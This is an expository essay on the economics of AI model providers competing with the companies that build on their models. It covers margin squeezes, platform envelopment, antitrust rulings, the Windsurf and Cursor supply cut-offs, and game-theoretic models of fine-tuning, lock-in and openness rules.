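A model provider can do a lot of damage to the companies that build on it through pricing alone, without refusing to supply them. Suppose a programmer uses tokens worth $100 a month at the provider's list price, which cost the provider $40 to produce. The provider can sell its own coding tool for a flat $60 a month and keep $20. A company that rents the same model and matches that price loses $40 before paying its staff, even if its tool is better. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. Volume discounts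 reduce it but rarely remove it.

In platform envelopment, a company enters another platform's market by bundling a version of the rival's product with its own, to win over the customers they share. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2007), in *Platform Envelopment*, give the example of RealNetworks, which had more than 90% of the market for streaming-media software in 1998. Microsoft added a free media player to Windows that was not much better than RealNetworks' player, and RealNetworks quickly lost market share.

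A simplified version of their model shows why this works even without a discount. Suppose 1,000 people each value the attacker's main product at between $0 and $100, spread evenly. Their valuations of the target's product are spread the same way and are independent of the first. Neither product costs anything to copy.

1. Each company earns most by charging $50. Each sells to 500 people and takes $25,000.
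2. The attacker makes its own version of the target's product. If it sold this separately for $50, the target could keep its customers by cutting its price slightly.
3. The attacker instead stops selling its main product alone and charges $100 for the pair. Everyone who values the main product at more than $50 now prefers the bundle to the target's product.
4. The target keeps only the 250 people who value its product at more than $50 and the attacker's main product at less. Its revenue halves to $12,500. The attacker sells 375 bundles and takes $37,500.

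The target could respond with a deeper price cut, but Eisenmann and colleagues report that its share still drops sharply when both companies set their best prices.

The method needs a main product that customers can't easily get elsewhere, and here AI differs from the Windows case. A programmer who wants Claude but prefers an independent coding tool can often have both, because the tool's maker pays for access to Claude. A programmer who doesn't insist on Claude can use a tool that runs on another company's model. A provider can make programmers choose between its model and an independent tool only by refusing to supply the tool's maker, and that works only if its model is clearly better than the others.

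Envelopment also fails more often than the famous cases suggest. Eisenmann and colleagues list 42 attempts. The attacker largely displaced the target in four, including the attacks on Netscape and RealNetworks. In 30, it got into the market but the target held its position, and in eight it failed or was doing badly. They picked the cases to illustrate their theory and judged them in 2010, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Two of the attackers that failed, eBay and Google, later bought their targets, PayPal and YouTube.

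### Which products did Amazon choose to sell?

Amazon sells goods itself and hosts independent sellers, and it can see what those sellers sell. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products in June 2013 that only independent sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

Amazon was more likely to start selling a product itself when the product was expensive, sold well and had good reviews. The odds were 25% higher for products rated above four stars than for unrated ones. They were about 10% lower for each additional customer question that sellers answered per month. Zhu and Liu treat these answers as a sign that a product takes effort to sell.

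This last result may explain why Intel behaved differently. In *Platform Leadership*, Gawer and Cusumano found that Intel tried not to compete with companies that made devices for its chips. Those companies had to spend heavily on products that worked only with Intel's technology, and they would have stopped if they had expected Intel to take the market. Amazon's sellers spend little on things they can use only on Amazon, so Amazon risks less by competing with them.

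Zhu and Liu then matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it hadn't. Shoppers paid $1.84 less on average for shipping on the products Amazon had entered, while prices were about the same, and those products sold more. Independent sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped them, and sellers who had faced Amazon cut their total listings by 24.1% compared with those who hadn't. Matching only accounts for differences that the researchers recorded, but a hidden factor would need a fairly strong effect to erase the main product-level results.

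Most application companies resemble Amazon's sellers more than Intel's partners, because little of their work is tied to one provider. By Zhu and Liu's reasoning, a provider therefore has less reason to stay out of their markets.

### What app developers did

Developers can react to a threat before the platform owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied this using Google's tendency to follow Apple. Between 2007 and 2015 Apple entered 31 markets where outside developers already sold iPhone apps, and Google entered 84% of the same markets on Android. An Apple launch therefore warned Android developers that Google might enter their market too.

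Wen and Zhu studied three such launches: a flashlight, a podcast player and a feature that locks a phone into a single app. They compared developers under threat with others in the same app categories. The threatened developers reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1% and raised prices by 1.8%. They updated their other apps 4% more often and released between 3% and 10% more new ones. Developers with popular apps instead increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8%, perhaps to prepare to compete or to attract a buyer. The study covered only three simple kinds of app, so its findings may not apply more generally.

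*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) compares apps in 22 markets that Apple entered between 2016 and 2021 with similar apps in Google's store. The title is developers' slang for what happened to Watson, a search app whose functions Apple built into its own product, Sherlock. About 22% fewer new competitors arrived after Apple's entry, but existing apps were no more likely to leave, and many markets showed no effect. When Apple built a feature into the iPhone's operating system, the share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points as developers moved to paid versions, but the share barely changed when Apple released a separate app.

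A platform owner's entry can also enlarge a market. Google released its own photo app for Android in 2015, and *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* finds that outside photo apps then became 9.6% more likely to release major updates. Leyden attributes this to the extra attention Google drew to photo apps. On the Chinese shopping site JD.com, independent sellers raised their prices by 1.2% and sold 4.8% more after the site introduced competing products, according to a research brief from UCLA Anderson Review.

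The effect therefore depends on the market and on whether the developer can sell on another platform. *Competing with the platform* (2024) reports that after Apple added a file manager to the iPhone in 2017, developers who sold only through Apple worked harder on the affected apps, while those who also sold on Android shifted their effort there.

### What the courts found about Microsoft

The US government sued Microsoft in May 1998 over its campaign against Netscape, whose browser could have made Windows easier to replace. The trial court ruled against Microsoft in 2000 and ordered it to split into two companies. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) upheld only part of the ruling on appeal.

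| What the case was about | Appeals court's ruling |
|---|---|
| Forbidding PC makers to remove the icon for Microsoft's browser or change the start-up sequence | Unlawful |
| Leaving the browser out of the Windows 98 tool for removing programs | Unlawful |
| Mixing browser code into Windows files, so that deleting one would cripple the other | Unlawful |
| Opening Microsoft's browser in some situations whatever the user had chosen | Microsoft not liable, because nobody rebutted its technical reasons |
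| Giving the browser away, and paying internet providers for customers who used it | Lawful |
| Tying the browser to Windows | Back to the trial court under a different test |
| Trying to monopolise the browser market | Finding reversed |

The court also cancelled the break-up order, partly because the trial judge had given secret interviews to reporters. The Justice Department then dropped its request for a break-up and settled.

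Under the ruling, Microsoft could make its browser as good and as cheap as it liked, but it could not use its control of Windows to block rivals' cheapest ways to reach users. The plaintiffs had to prove harm to competition, not just to one competitor. They also had to prove monopoly power, which they did by pointing to Microsoft's share of more than 95% of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs.

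By that standard, a provider that undercuts its customers with a cheap coding agent has probably done nothing illegal in the United States, because no model provider has anything like Microsoft's share. The Supreme Court went further in 2009 in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, which independent internet providers brought against a telephone company that sold them access to its lines. The Court ruled that a margin squeeze is not an offence in itself if the supplier has no legal duty to deal with its rivals. European law is stricter. In a 2011 case about the Swedish telephone company TeliaSonera, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break the law through a margin squeeze alone.

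A company that wins its case may still win too late to benefit. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court noted that six years had passed since the first disputed conduct and that technology had changed in that time. Few application companies could wait that long for a remedy.

### Coding tools against their suppliers

Coding is the clearest AI case because the providers' own agents do the same job as their customers' products. In 2025 Anthropic added Claude Code to its flat-rate subscriptions. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces a notice from an outside tool warning that Anthropic bills subscribers' use of the tool per token instead of counting it against their plan. OpenAI was more open in August 2026. Reece's *More on Cursor* (2026) reports that its $20 subscription also worked in Apple's programming software and an independent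 agent, though not in Cursor.

Under this arrangement, a reseller loses its best customers first, because the heaviest users save most by moving to the provider's flat rate. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, reports that business customers switched to Anthropic's flat rate in July 2026 in response to Cursor's higher prices. Others left both companies for open-source harnesses, which cut some coding bills by up to 97%. So a provider that squeezes its resellers can also push customers towards tools that work with any model.

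### Two cut-offs

Anthropic and OpenAI have each withdrawn models from a coding company around a change of ownership. In early June 2025, Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, learned that it would lose nearly all of the Claude 3 capacity it bought directly from Anthropic. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company. Windsurf removed the models from its free plan, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount.

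Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, after news reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, and Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf. By July 16, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again, now with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. This sequence suggests that Anthropic cut access mainly because it expected OpenAI to own Windsurf.

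OpenAI ended its arrangement with Cursor in August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor. Reece explains that Cursor had paid OpenAI for models and included them in its own subscriptions. Users with their own OpenAI accounts could still connect them and pay per token. Within a day, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised that Anthropic would keep increasing the computing capacity it gave Cursor and said he looked forward to working with SpaceX, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026).

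Neither company lost access simply because it had built a successful product, and both quickly found another good model. Anthropic's future decisions are hard to predict because it chose to keep supplying a company owned by a rival model maker, even though it had refused to supply Windsurf for much the same reason.

### Law, medicine, finance and office work

Providers have moved into other fields too. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial analysts in July 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI announced products for hospitals in January 2026.

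The sharpest reaction was in law. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released free plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, including one that reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements. A few days later, shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer each fell by more than a tenth in a day. The plugin was mostly a set of written instructions and settings, so Anthropic had entered the market without a specially trained legal model. Share prices reflect investors' fears, though, and are little evidence of how many lawyers changed software. Thomson Reuters was also an Anthropic customer, and Harvey, whose legal software competes with the plugin, was a launch partner in the Claude Marketplace, which Anthropic announced in March 2026.

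Microsoft invested in OpenAI and built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, then named OpenAI as a competitor in its July 2024 annual report. In 2025, it released its own large language model and added Anthropic's models to the office version of Copilot. Microsoft had thus found a second supplier and begun developing a substitute for OpenAI's models, as smaller application companies would like to do.

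### A reason to train a model that is worse

The cost formula for fine-tuning assumed that a company could always go on renting the general model. Dropping that assumption adds one term. Let p be the chance in any month that the provider cuts the company off or raises its price sharply, and D the loss that a model of its own would prevent. With the other symbols as before, fine-tuning pays if

nL[(g − s) + c(e_g − e_s)] + LpD > F + ML

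The insurance term, pD, can justify a company's own model even if it saves no money and makes more mistakes than the supplier's. Suppose the fixed costs are $4,500 a month, as in the earlier example, and p is 1%. Then pD alone covers them if D is at least $450,000.

Most companies have a much smaller D. A bank that sorts complaints could switch to another provider's model after perhaps $10,000 of testing, so its insurance is worth about $100 a month. D is large for a company whose whole product depends on one model, whose customers would notice a weaker one, and whose supplier sells a competing product. Cursor fitted that description, but few other companies do.

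Cursor's Composer models also let it sell below its suppliers' prices. In July 2026 it launched a plan for India that runs on its own models and costs 649 rupees, about $7 a month. Popa (2026) reports in *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models* that this is a third of the price of its Pro plan. A company that pays list price for every token would find it hard to offer such a plan.

Fine-tuning protects a company from its model provider only if nobody can withdraw the base model. Tuning a GPT model does not protect a company from OpenAI, as customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service have found now that it is closing.

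Contract terms limit how a company can train a model to replace the one it rents. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. An application company's best training data are often records of finished jobs, which are partly model outputs if a rented model did the work. The company can still use what its own staff and customers wrote, including their corrections. OpenAI's business terms have made an exception for models that classify data, provided the customer doesn't sell them. A bank could therefore train a private complaint classifier on GPT's answers, but a coding company could not safely train a rival agent that way.

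Providers do enforce these terms. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is normal in the industry.

### Why a provider might hold back

Providers earn money from the companies they compete with. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that Cursor and its rival GitHub Copilot accounted for a large share of Anthropic's API revenue. Pushing out such a customer is worthwhile only if most of the customer's users move to the provider's own product, and some would choose a tool that runs on another provider's model.

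Rival model providers are keen to win over application companies. OpenAI's discounts drew the software companies Replit and Rippling away from Anthropic in autumn 2026, with Rippling moving its coding work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which summarises reporting by The Information. An application company with a real alternative can threaten to leave, and its supplier has to consider that when setting prices.

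A provider also can't make every product. Most uses of AI need connections to particular records, people who know the trade and someone to answer when things go wrong. Amazon avoided products that took that kind of effort. The need for this work protects software for hospitals and courts better than general coding or writing tools, which a provider's own staff use every day and know how to improve.

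These arguments hold best while several models are about equally good. If one provider pulled well ahead, its customers would have no comparable alternative, and it would have less reason to keep their goodwill.

### What competition authorities have said

Authorities began to look at foundation models in 2023. Most of their work concerns the large technology companies that supply model makers with computing power, money and access to users.

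In September 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for the foundation model market in its initial report, including that businesses should have a choice of ways to use models and that companies should avoid anti-competitive bundling. In April 2024 it reported more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that companies that control key inputs might restrict access to protect themselves from competition. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

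In a joint statement in July 2024, the British authority, the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission named similar risks and called for fair dealing, interoperability and choice. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the deals gave the cloud companies rights such as a share of revenue and access to sensitive technical and business information, and could make it harder for the model makers to switch cloud providers. In September 2025, a US judge barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, as part of the remedy in its search monopoly case.

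The European Commission's most direct action has sought to protect model providers from a platform owner. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to keep general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT off its business service, while its own assistant remained available. The Commission opened an investigation that December, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order the company to suspend the policy temporarily.

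Broader platform rules only partly cover application companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts designated companies from favouring their own products. Its list of regulated services includes operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not foundation models as such. A US bill reintroduced in 2026 would stop large platforms from using business customers' private data to compete with them. Leyden argues against blanket restrictions and prefers case-by-case oversight, because the effects of Apple's entry varied so much between markets.

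## What do economic models say about how providers and application companies divide the profit?

A provider that sells through an API and the companies that build products with its model need each other to earn revenue. How they divide that revenue depends on what each adds to the product, how many rivals each has, and how easily the application company can change providers. Several groups of economists and computer scientists have modeled this by writing down what each firm earns and spends, assuming that each maximizes its profit, and calculating the result. When two of these studies disagree about fine-tuning, the cause is usually an assumption that we can identify and question.

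### A bargain over one product

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game between a provider (the "generalist") and an application company (the "specialist"). The simplest version has three steps.

1. The two agree that the provider will receive a share d of the revenue. The application company keeps the rest, 1 − d.
2. The provider decides how good to make its general model. Reaching performance x costs it ax².
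3. The application company decides how much performance, y, to add by fine-tuning. This costs it by².

The finished product has performance x + y and earns x + y in revenue. In step 3, each extra unit of performance brings the application company 1 − d and costs it 2by, so it stops tuning at y = (1 − d) ÷ 2b. By the same reasoning, the provider stops at x = d ÷ 2a.

Suppose the two firms split the revenue equally and a and b are both 1. The general model reaches 0.25 and tuning adds another 0.25, so the product earns 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

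Suppose that better chips and training methods cut a to 0.25. The general model's performance rises to 1, tuning still adds 0.25, and the product earns 1.25. Tuning's share of performance falls from half to a fifth, yet the application company's profit triples to 0.5625, because it receives half the revenue of a much better product and spends no more than before. The provider's profit doubles to 0.375.

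So in this game an application company can earn more while contributing a smaller part of the product. This result depends on the assumption that tuning adds the same amount, at the same cost and for the same revenue, no matter how good the general model already is.

It also depends on the equal split. Laufer and colleagues compare several other ways of setting d, which they present as proposals for how the firms should divide the revenue, not as forecasts. The table applies their formulas to the case with the cheaper general model.

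| How the two settle the share | Provider's share | Final performance | Added by tuning | Provider's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company dictates | 43% | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Equal revenue | 50% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Equal profits | 62% | 1.43 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Largest combined profit | 80% | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
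| Provider dictates | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Even an application company that could dictate the terms would give the provider 43% of the revenue, because a provider with a smaller share would build a worse model. This incentive to share revenue is probably much weaker in practice, because a provider builds one model for thousands of customers, and what any one of them pays hardly affects how much the provider invests.

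The bottom row is more worrying for application companies. A provider with all the bargaining power shares revenue only if the application company can improve the product more cheaply by tuning than the provider can by improving the general model, that is, if b is smaller than a. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, the provider would keep two thirds of the revenue and leave the application company a third to encourage tuning.

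### When tuning has little left to add

Laufer and colleagues also sort application companies into three groups. Contributors tune the model before selling a product, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out of the market. A company's group usually depends on whether its share of the revenue would cover its fixed costs if it sold the general model untouched, and whether a first small step of tuning would bring in more than it costs.

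In the example above, the first small step of tuning costs almost nothing, so the application company always tunes a little. To see what happens when a better general model leaves less to gain from tuning, suppose that a product with performance p earns 2p − p². Each improvement then adds less revenue than the one before, and revenue stops rising at a performance of 1. The company keeps half the revenue, pays 0.3 to enter the market and spends 0.2y + y² on tuning.

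| General model's performance | Profit without tuning | Profit with the best amount of tuning | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.06 | Stays out |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.09 | Tunes, adding 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | Sells the general model as it is |

As the general model improves, an application company first stays out of the market, then enters and fine-tunes, and finally stops fine-tuning. Better general models can therefore increase fine-tuning for some years by making new products worth selling, and reduce it later. OpenAI's customers may have followed this path between 2021 and 2026, although OpenAI also stopped them from fine-tuning its newest models.

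The company in this example earns the most when it has stopped tuning, but only because it has no competitors in its field. If it adds nothing to a model that anyone can rent, another company can sell the same product for less. Laufer and colleagues assume one application company per field, so their game leaves out this competition.

### Two rivals on the same model

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model two competing application companies that build on the same provider's model. Their example is legal software, where Harvey and Thomson Reuters have both tuned OpenAI's models. The provider sets a price per unit of training data and a price per request. Each company then decides how much data to train on, sees the quality of its rival's product, and sets its own price. A product's quality equals the quality of the base model plus the amount of training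 data, and customers move towards whichever product is cheaper or better.

In Qian and colleagues' model, the provider's profit and consumers' gains (the value consumers get from the products beyond what they pay) always rise as the provider's computing costs fall. Falling costs reduce the two companies' profits while computing is still expensive, and raise them only once it is cheap enough. The next table shows one case, in which customers respond equally to differences in price and quality and preparing the data has a cost coefficient of 1.

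| Provider's computing cost | Training data per company | Provider's profit | Each company's profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high for any tuning | 0 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.355 | 0.053 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.381 | 0.052 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 0.444 | 0.057 | 0.197 |

From the first row to the last, the provider's profit rises by a third, consumers' gain by about three quarters, and each company's profit by only 2%. In the middle rows, both companies would do better if neither could tune. Each trains on more data to get ahead, but its rival does the same, so neither wins customers from the other. Both pay to prepare the extra data, and the provider raises its price per request slightly because better products attract more use.

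The two companies are identical in this game, so each can match whatever the other does. The result applies to companies that tune on similar data, such as two firms that buy the same collection of court rulings. A company with useful records that its rival can't obtain would keep more of the benefit.

When customers care more about quality, competing application companies spend more on tuning, so consumers and the provider gain and the companies lose. When customers care more about price, the companies can earn more, because the provider may cut what it charges them by more than their own prices fall. Consumers benefit from stronger price competition only if computing or data preparation is expensive. If both are cheap, the companies cut back on tuning so much that the loss of quality outweighs the lower prices.

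### What one seller charges different buyers

Laufer and colleagues assume the two sides negotiate, but most customers pay a listed price. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable prices for a single seller that can't tell how much each buyer values its model. Buyers choose how many tokens to use for input, output and fine-tuning, and each extra token helps less than the one before.

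In the main example, all three uses of tokens matter equally, and a single number v between 0 and 1 summarises how much a buyer values good results across all its tasks. The seller earns the most by offering a choice of contracts, each with an upfront fee and a price per token.

| Buyer's value (v) | Upfront fee | Price per token, as a multiple of cost | Does the buyer tune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 2.0 | No |
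| 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.3 | Just short of worthwhile |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.0 | Yes |

Only buyers that need many tokens will pay 0.71 upfront to make them cheaper. The 56% of buyers with v below a third buy nothing. The seller keeps about 60% of the total gain from trade and the buyers keep 40%. A better base model would increase the total gain without changing this split, which depends only on how widely buyers' values vary.

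A better base model reduces tuning. When prices equal cost, a buyer tunes only if v is greater than ½ × Q^(1/4), where Q is the quality of the base model. A quarter of buyers would tune with Q at 1, 16% with Q at 2, and none with Q at 16. At the single seller's higher prices, only 11% would tune with Q at 1 and 7% with Q at 2. Buyers with the most valuable work are the last to stop tuning as Q rises, because they spread the cost of training over more use.

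The three studies therefore disagree about what happens to tuning when the general model improves.

| Study | Effect of a better general model on tuning | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues, simple version | None | Every unit of performance earns the same |
| Qian and colleagues | Each company tunes more | Better products attract more customers, which makes further quality worth more |
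| Bergemann and colleagues | Fewer buyers tune | Tuning adds to base quality, and each addition helps less |

The *LLM-as-Jev* results fit the last assumption best, because tuning a larger model brought diminishing returns on broad tests. The simple version of Laufer and colleagues' game may fit better on tasks that depend on an organisation's unwritten conventions.

OpenAI's prices did not match the theory in one respect. Bergemann and colleagues mention higher markups for heavier users in their abstract, but in their formulas the markup per token falls as the buyer's value rises, and only the upfront fee goes up. High-value buyers are the ones who tune, so they should pay less per token, yet in January 2025 OpenAI charged more per token for a tuned model than for the same model untuned. A likely reason is that tuned models cost more to run. Bergemann and colleagues assume they don't, though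 requests for one customer's private model are harder to batch.

A later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), is closer to how large customers buy. In this model, the best contract is a committed budget, which the buyer pays in advance and then spends on any kind of token at cost. Large OpenAI customers already make similar commitments. The paper also adds competition from open-source models, which changes how many buyers the leading provider serves and how much computing each one buys.

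### Lock-in to one model

None of these games has a second round, so they can't show what happens when an application company has built up experience with one provider's model and a rival provider appears. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies that case. It uses "fine-tuning" to mean any costly adaptation, including prompting, retrieval and building agents, so its results also cover companies that never change a model's weights.

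In the first period, a single provider charges either a high or a low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be. Greater openness, through documentation, tools, licence terms and downloadable weights, makes adaptation cheaper. The application company then decides how much to adapt the model, and a better-adapted product gets more use. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the application company chooses again.

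Two things pull in opposite directions when it chooses. Its staff have learned how the first provider's model behaves, which makes further work on that model cheaper. But the documents and tools that the provider published also help with adapting the rival's model. The application company stays if

k × (use in the first period) ≥ openness in the first period

where k measures how much the company learns from each unit of use. This learning applies only to the first provider's models. The first provider can respond in one of three ways.

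- Harvest: it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave.
- Defend: it charges the high fee and restricts openness, so that the rival's model stays harder to adapt.
- Dominate: it charges the low fee, which encourages so much early use that the customer stays even though the model is fairly open.

The next table applies the formulas to the values in one of Xu and colleagues' charts. The application company earns 5 per unit of use before costs, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. Profits cover both periods.

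| Strength of learning (k) | Provider's strategy | First fee | Openness | Application company's profit | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 35.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 19.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 42.7 | 9.5 |

The application company does worst with a moderate amount of lock-in. When learning is weak, the company can switch to the rival provider and still benefit from everything the first provider published. When learning is strong, the first provider charges little at first to win the company's long-term business. When learning is moderate, the provider keeps the company from leaving by making adaptation harder. This cuts the application company's profit by almost half and earns the provider only about 3% more than letting the company leave.

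Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. This resembles a switch from Harvest to Defend, but a change in Meta's costs or plans could also explain it.

For many companies k is probably small, since their prompts and tests often carry over to another model. It is probably larger for companies with long-running agents.

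### Why an openness rule can backfire

In Xu and colleagues' game, if a government requires full openness, the application company will leave in the second period whatever the first provider does. The provider has no future business to protect, so it charges the high fee in the first period. The rule's effect depends on what the provider was doing before.

- Under Harvest, nothing changes, because the model was already fully open.
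- Under Defend, the fee stays the same and the model becomes easier to adapt. With k at 0.21, the amount of adaptation rises from 1.7 to 3.1 in the first period and from 7.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare, which adds up the profits of all the firms and the gains to users, goes up.
- Under Dominate, the provider gives up its low fee. With k at 0.26, the fee jumps from 0.5 to 2.5, while openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.50. Adaptation falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, in the second. Total welfare falls by about 3%.

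Xu and colleagues call this last outcome the openness trap. It happens only when the loss in the first period outweighs the gain in the second. With the values used here, k must be between 0.257 and 0.267 for that to happen, while the rule raises welfare for any k from 0.192 up to 0.257. Above 0.267 the provider could keep its customer even with a fully open model, and the analysis does not go beyond that point. Other values would move these limits, but on this evidence the trap is a reason to check how providers would change their prices, and a weak argument against openness rules in general.

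The trap can also disappear if the application company can transfer its experience to the rival's model, because the first provider then finds it harder to keep the customer by charging a low fee. It can also disappear if the published material is of little use with other models. A rule that sends information only to a regulator need not help rivals in the same way. The EU's AI Act, for instance, separates technical documents for authorities and business customers from a public summary of the training data. If a rival has to pay to enter the market, a full-openness rule may make entry worthwhile, and consumers can then gain from having a choice.

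### Subsidies and mergers

Several Chinese cities pay part of companies' computing bills. According to Qian and colleagues, Beijing spends 100 million yuan a year on companies that provide large-model services and covers up to 30% of their computing costs. In their model, such a subsidy always benefits the provider and consumers, because it makes tuning cheaper and products better. It lowers application companies' profits when computing is expensive, for the same reason that cheaper computing does. Consumers gain more than the subsidy costs only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap and the subsidy rate isn't too high.

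Xu and colleagues model a subsidy paid to the application company for each unit of use, and find that the provider may respond by raising its first-period fee by more than the subsidy. In their example, the subsidy is 0.5. When k is 0.185, the subsidy leads the provider to switch from Dominate to Defend, restricting openness and raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The application company's first-period payment, net of the subsidy, rises from 0.8 to 2.0, and its profit falls from 25.2 to 22.2. This happens only for k between 0.180 and 0.187. For k between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy instead moves the provider from Defend to Harvest, and both providers, the application company and its users all gain. A government could guard against the harmful case by monitoring fees and openness after it introduces a subsidy.

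Xu and colleagues also model a merger between the provider and the application company. The merger removes the fee between them, so the merged firm adapts the model more. In the main version of the game, it also stops using rivals' models. With the values from their first chart, the merger raises the two firms' combined profit if k is above about 0.12 and benefits users if k is above about 0.17. Below those levels, losing the rival's model does more harm than removing the fee does good. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor had both effects, because Cursor gained an in-house supplier and lost OpenAI's models. Cursor kept Anthropic's models, however, and in the extended version of the game, welfare is higher when the merged firm can still use a rival's model where that is more profitable.

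### What the economists leave out

The models in Laufer and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, and the first version of Bergemann and colleagues' study have a single provider. This assumption matters most for how the firms divide the profit. In Qian and colleagues' game, the provider charges about 0.5 for each request, though answering it costs nothing. If a second, equally good provider pushed that price down to zero, each application company's profit without tuning would quadruple, from 0.056 to 0.222. Xu and colleagues include a rival, but its fee never changes. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that competition between real providers strongly affects what application companies pay.

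No study models a provider that launches a rival product while still supplying the application company, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their coding agents. Laufer and colleagues' game could include part of this, because it has a term for what each side earns if the talks fail, which they set to zero. Suppose the provider could earn 0.6 by selling its own product instead. In the example with the cheaper general model, it would then refuse any share of revenue below about 70%, and the most the application company could earn would fall from 0.57 to 0.44, even if the provider never launched the product.

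The studies also leave out how quickly language models change. In Laufer and colleagues' game the provider sets its model's quality only once. Qian and colleagues take that quality as given, as do Bergemann and colleagues in their first version, and in Xu and colleagues' game the rival's model is no better than the first provider's. In practice a company may have to repeat its adaptation within a year, and the provider has to keep old models running for customers who have tuned them. This gap is serious because in both Qian and colleagues' and Bergemann and colleagues' analyses, providers profit from selling tuning. Neither analysis can explain why OpenAI would close a service that, by their reasoning, should have earned it money. The most obvious omission is the cost of maintaining old models.

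### Predictions that someone could test

Researchers could test the studies' different predictions about tuning by following the same companies through several generations of base models and recording how much each company spends on training. They would have to count only companies that were free to tune the newest models, which rules out most of OpenAI's customers.

Testing Qian and colleagues' result would require data on the profit margins of close rivals that tune the same provider's model, before and after a fall in the price of training. If the result holds, the provider's profit should rise while the rivals' margins shrink or hardly move. Private companies rarely publish margins for a single product, so an investigation by a competition authority is a more likely source than company accounts. It could also show whether large customers pay more upfront and less per token, as Bergemann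 and colleagues' formulas imply.

Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment that a large company could run itself. The company would give its teams different amounts of practice with one provider's model, then set them all the same new tasks, some on that model and some on a rival's, with a fixed standard of quality. If practice saves as much time on the rival's model as on the familiar one, the company's experience is portable and the provider has little power over the company. If practice saves time only on the familiar model, the time saved is a measure of the company's lock-in, which it can use when it next negotiates a contract.

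## Where can a lasting advantage come from?

Lock-in to one provider's model protects that provider's profits, though perhaps only for a while. Companies that invent something often earn little from it, and the reasons help show which other advantages last and who can hold them.

### Teece's two questions

The economist David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) explains why imitators and suppliers often profit more from an innovation than its inventors do. His explanation rests on two questions.

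1. Can the inventor stop others from copying the invention, through patents, secrecy or know-how that is hard to pass on?
2. Who owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to earn money from the invention, such as factories, sales channels and repair services?

If copying is hard, the inventor has time to build or buy whatever else it needs. If copying is easy, most of the profit tends to go to companies with complementary assets that rivals can't readily get.

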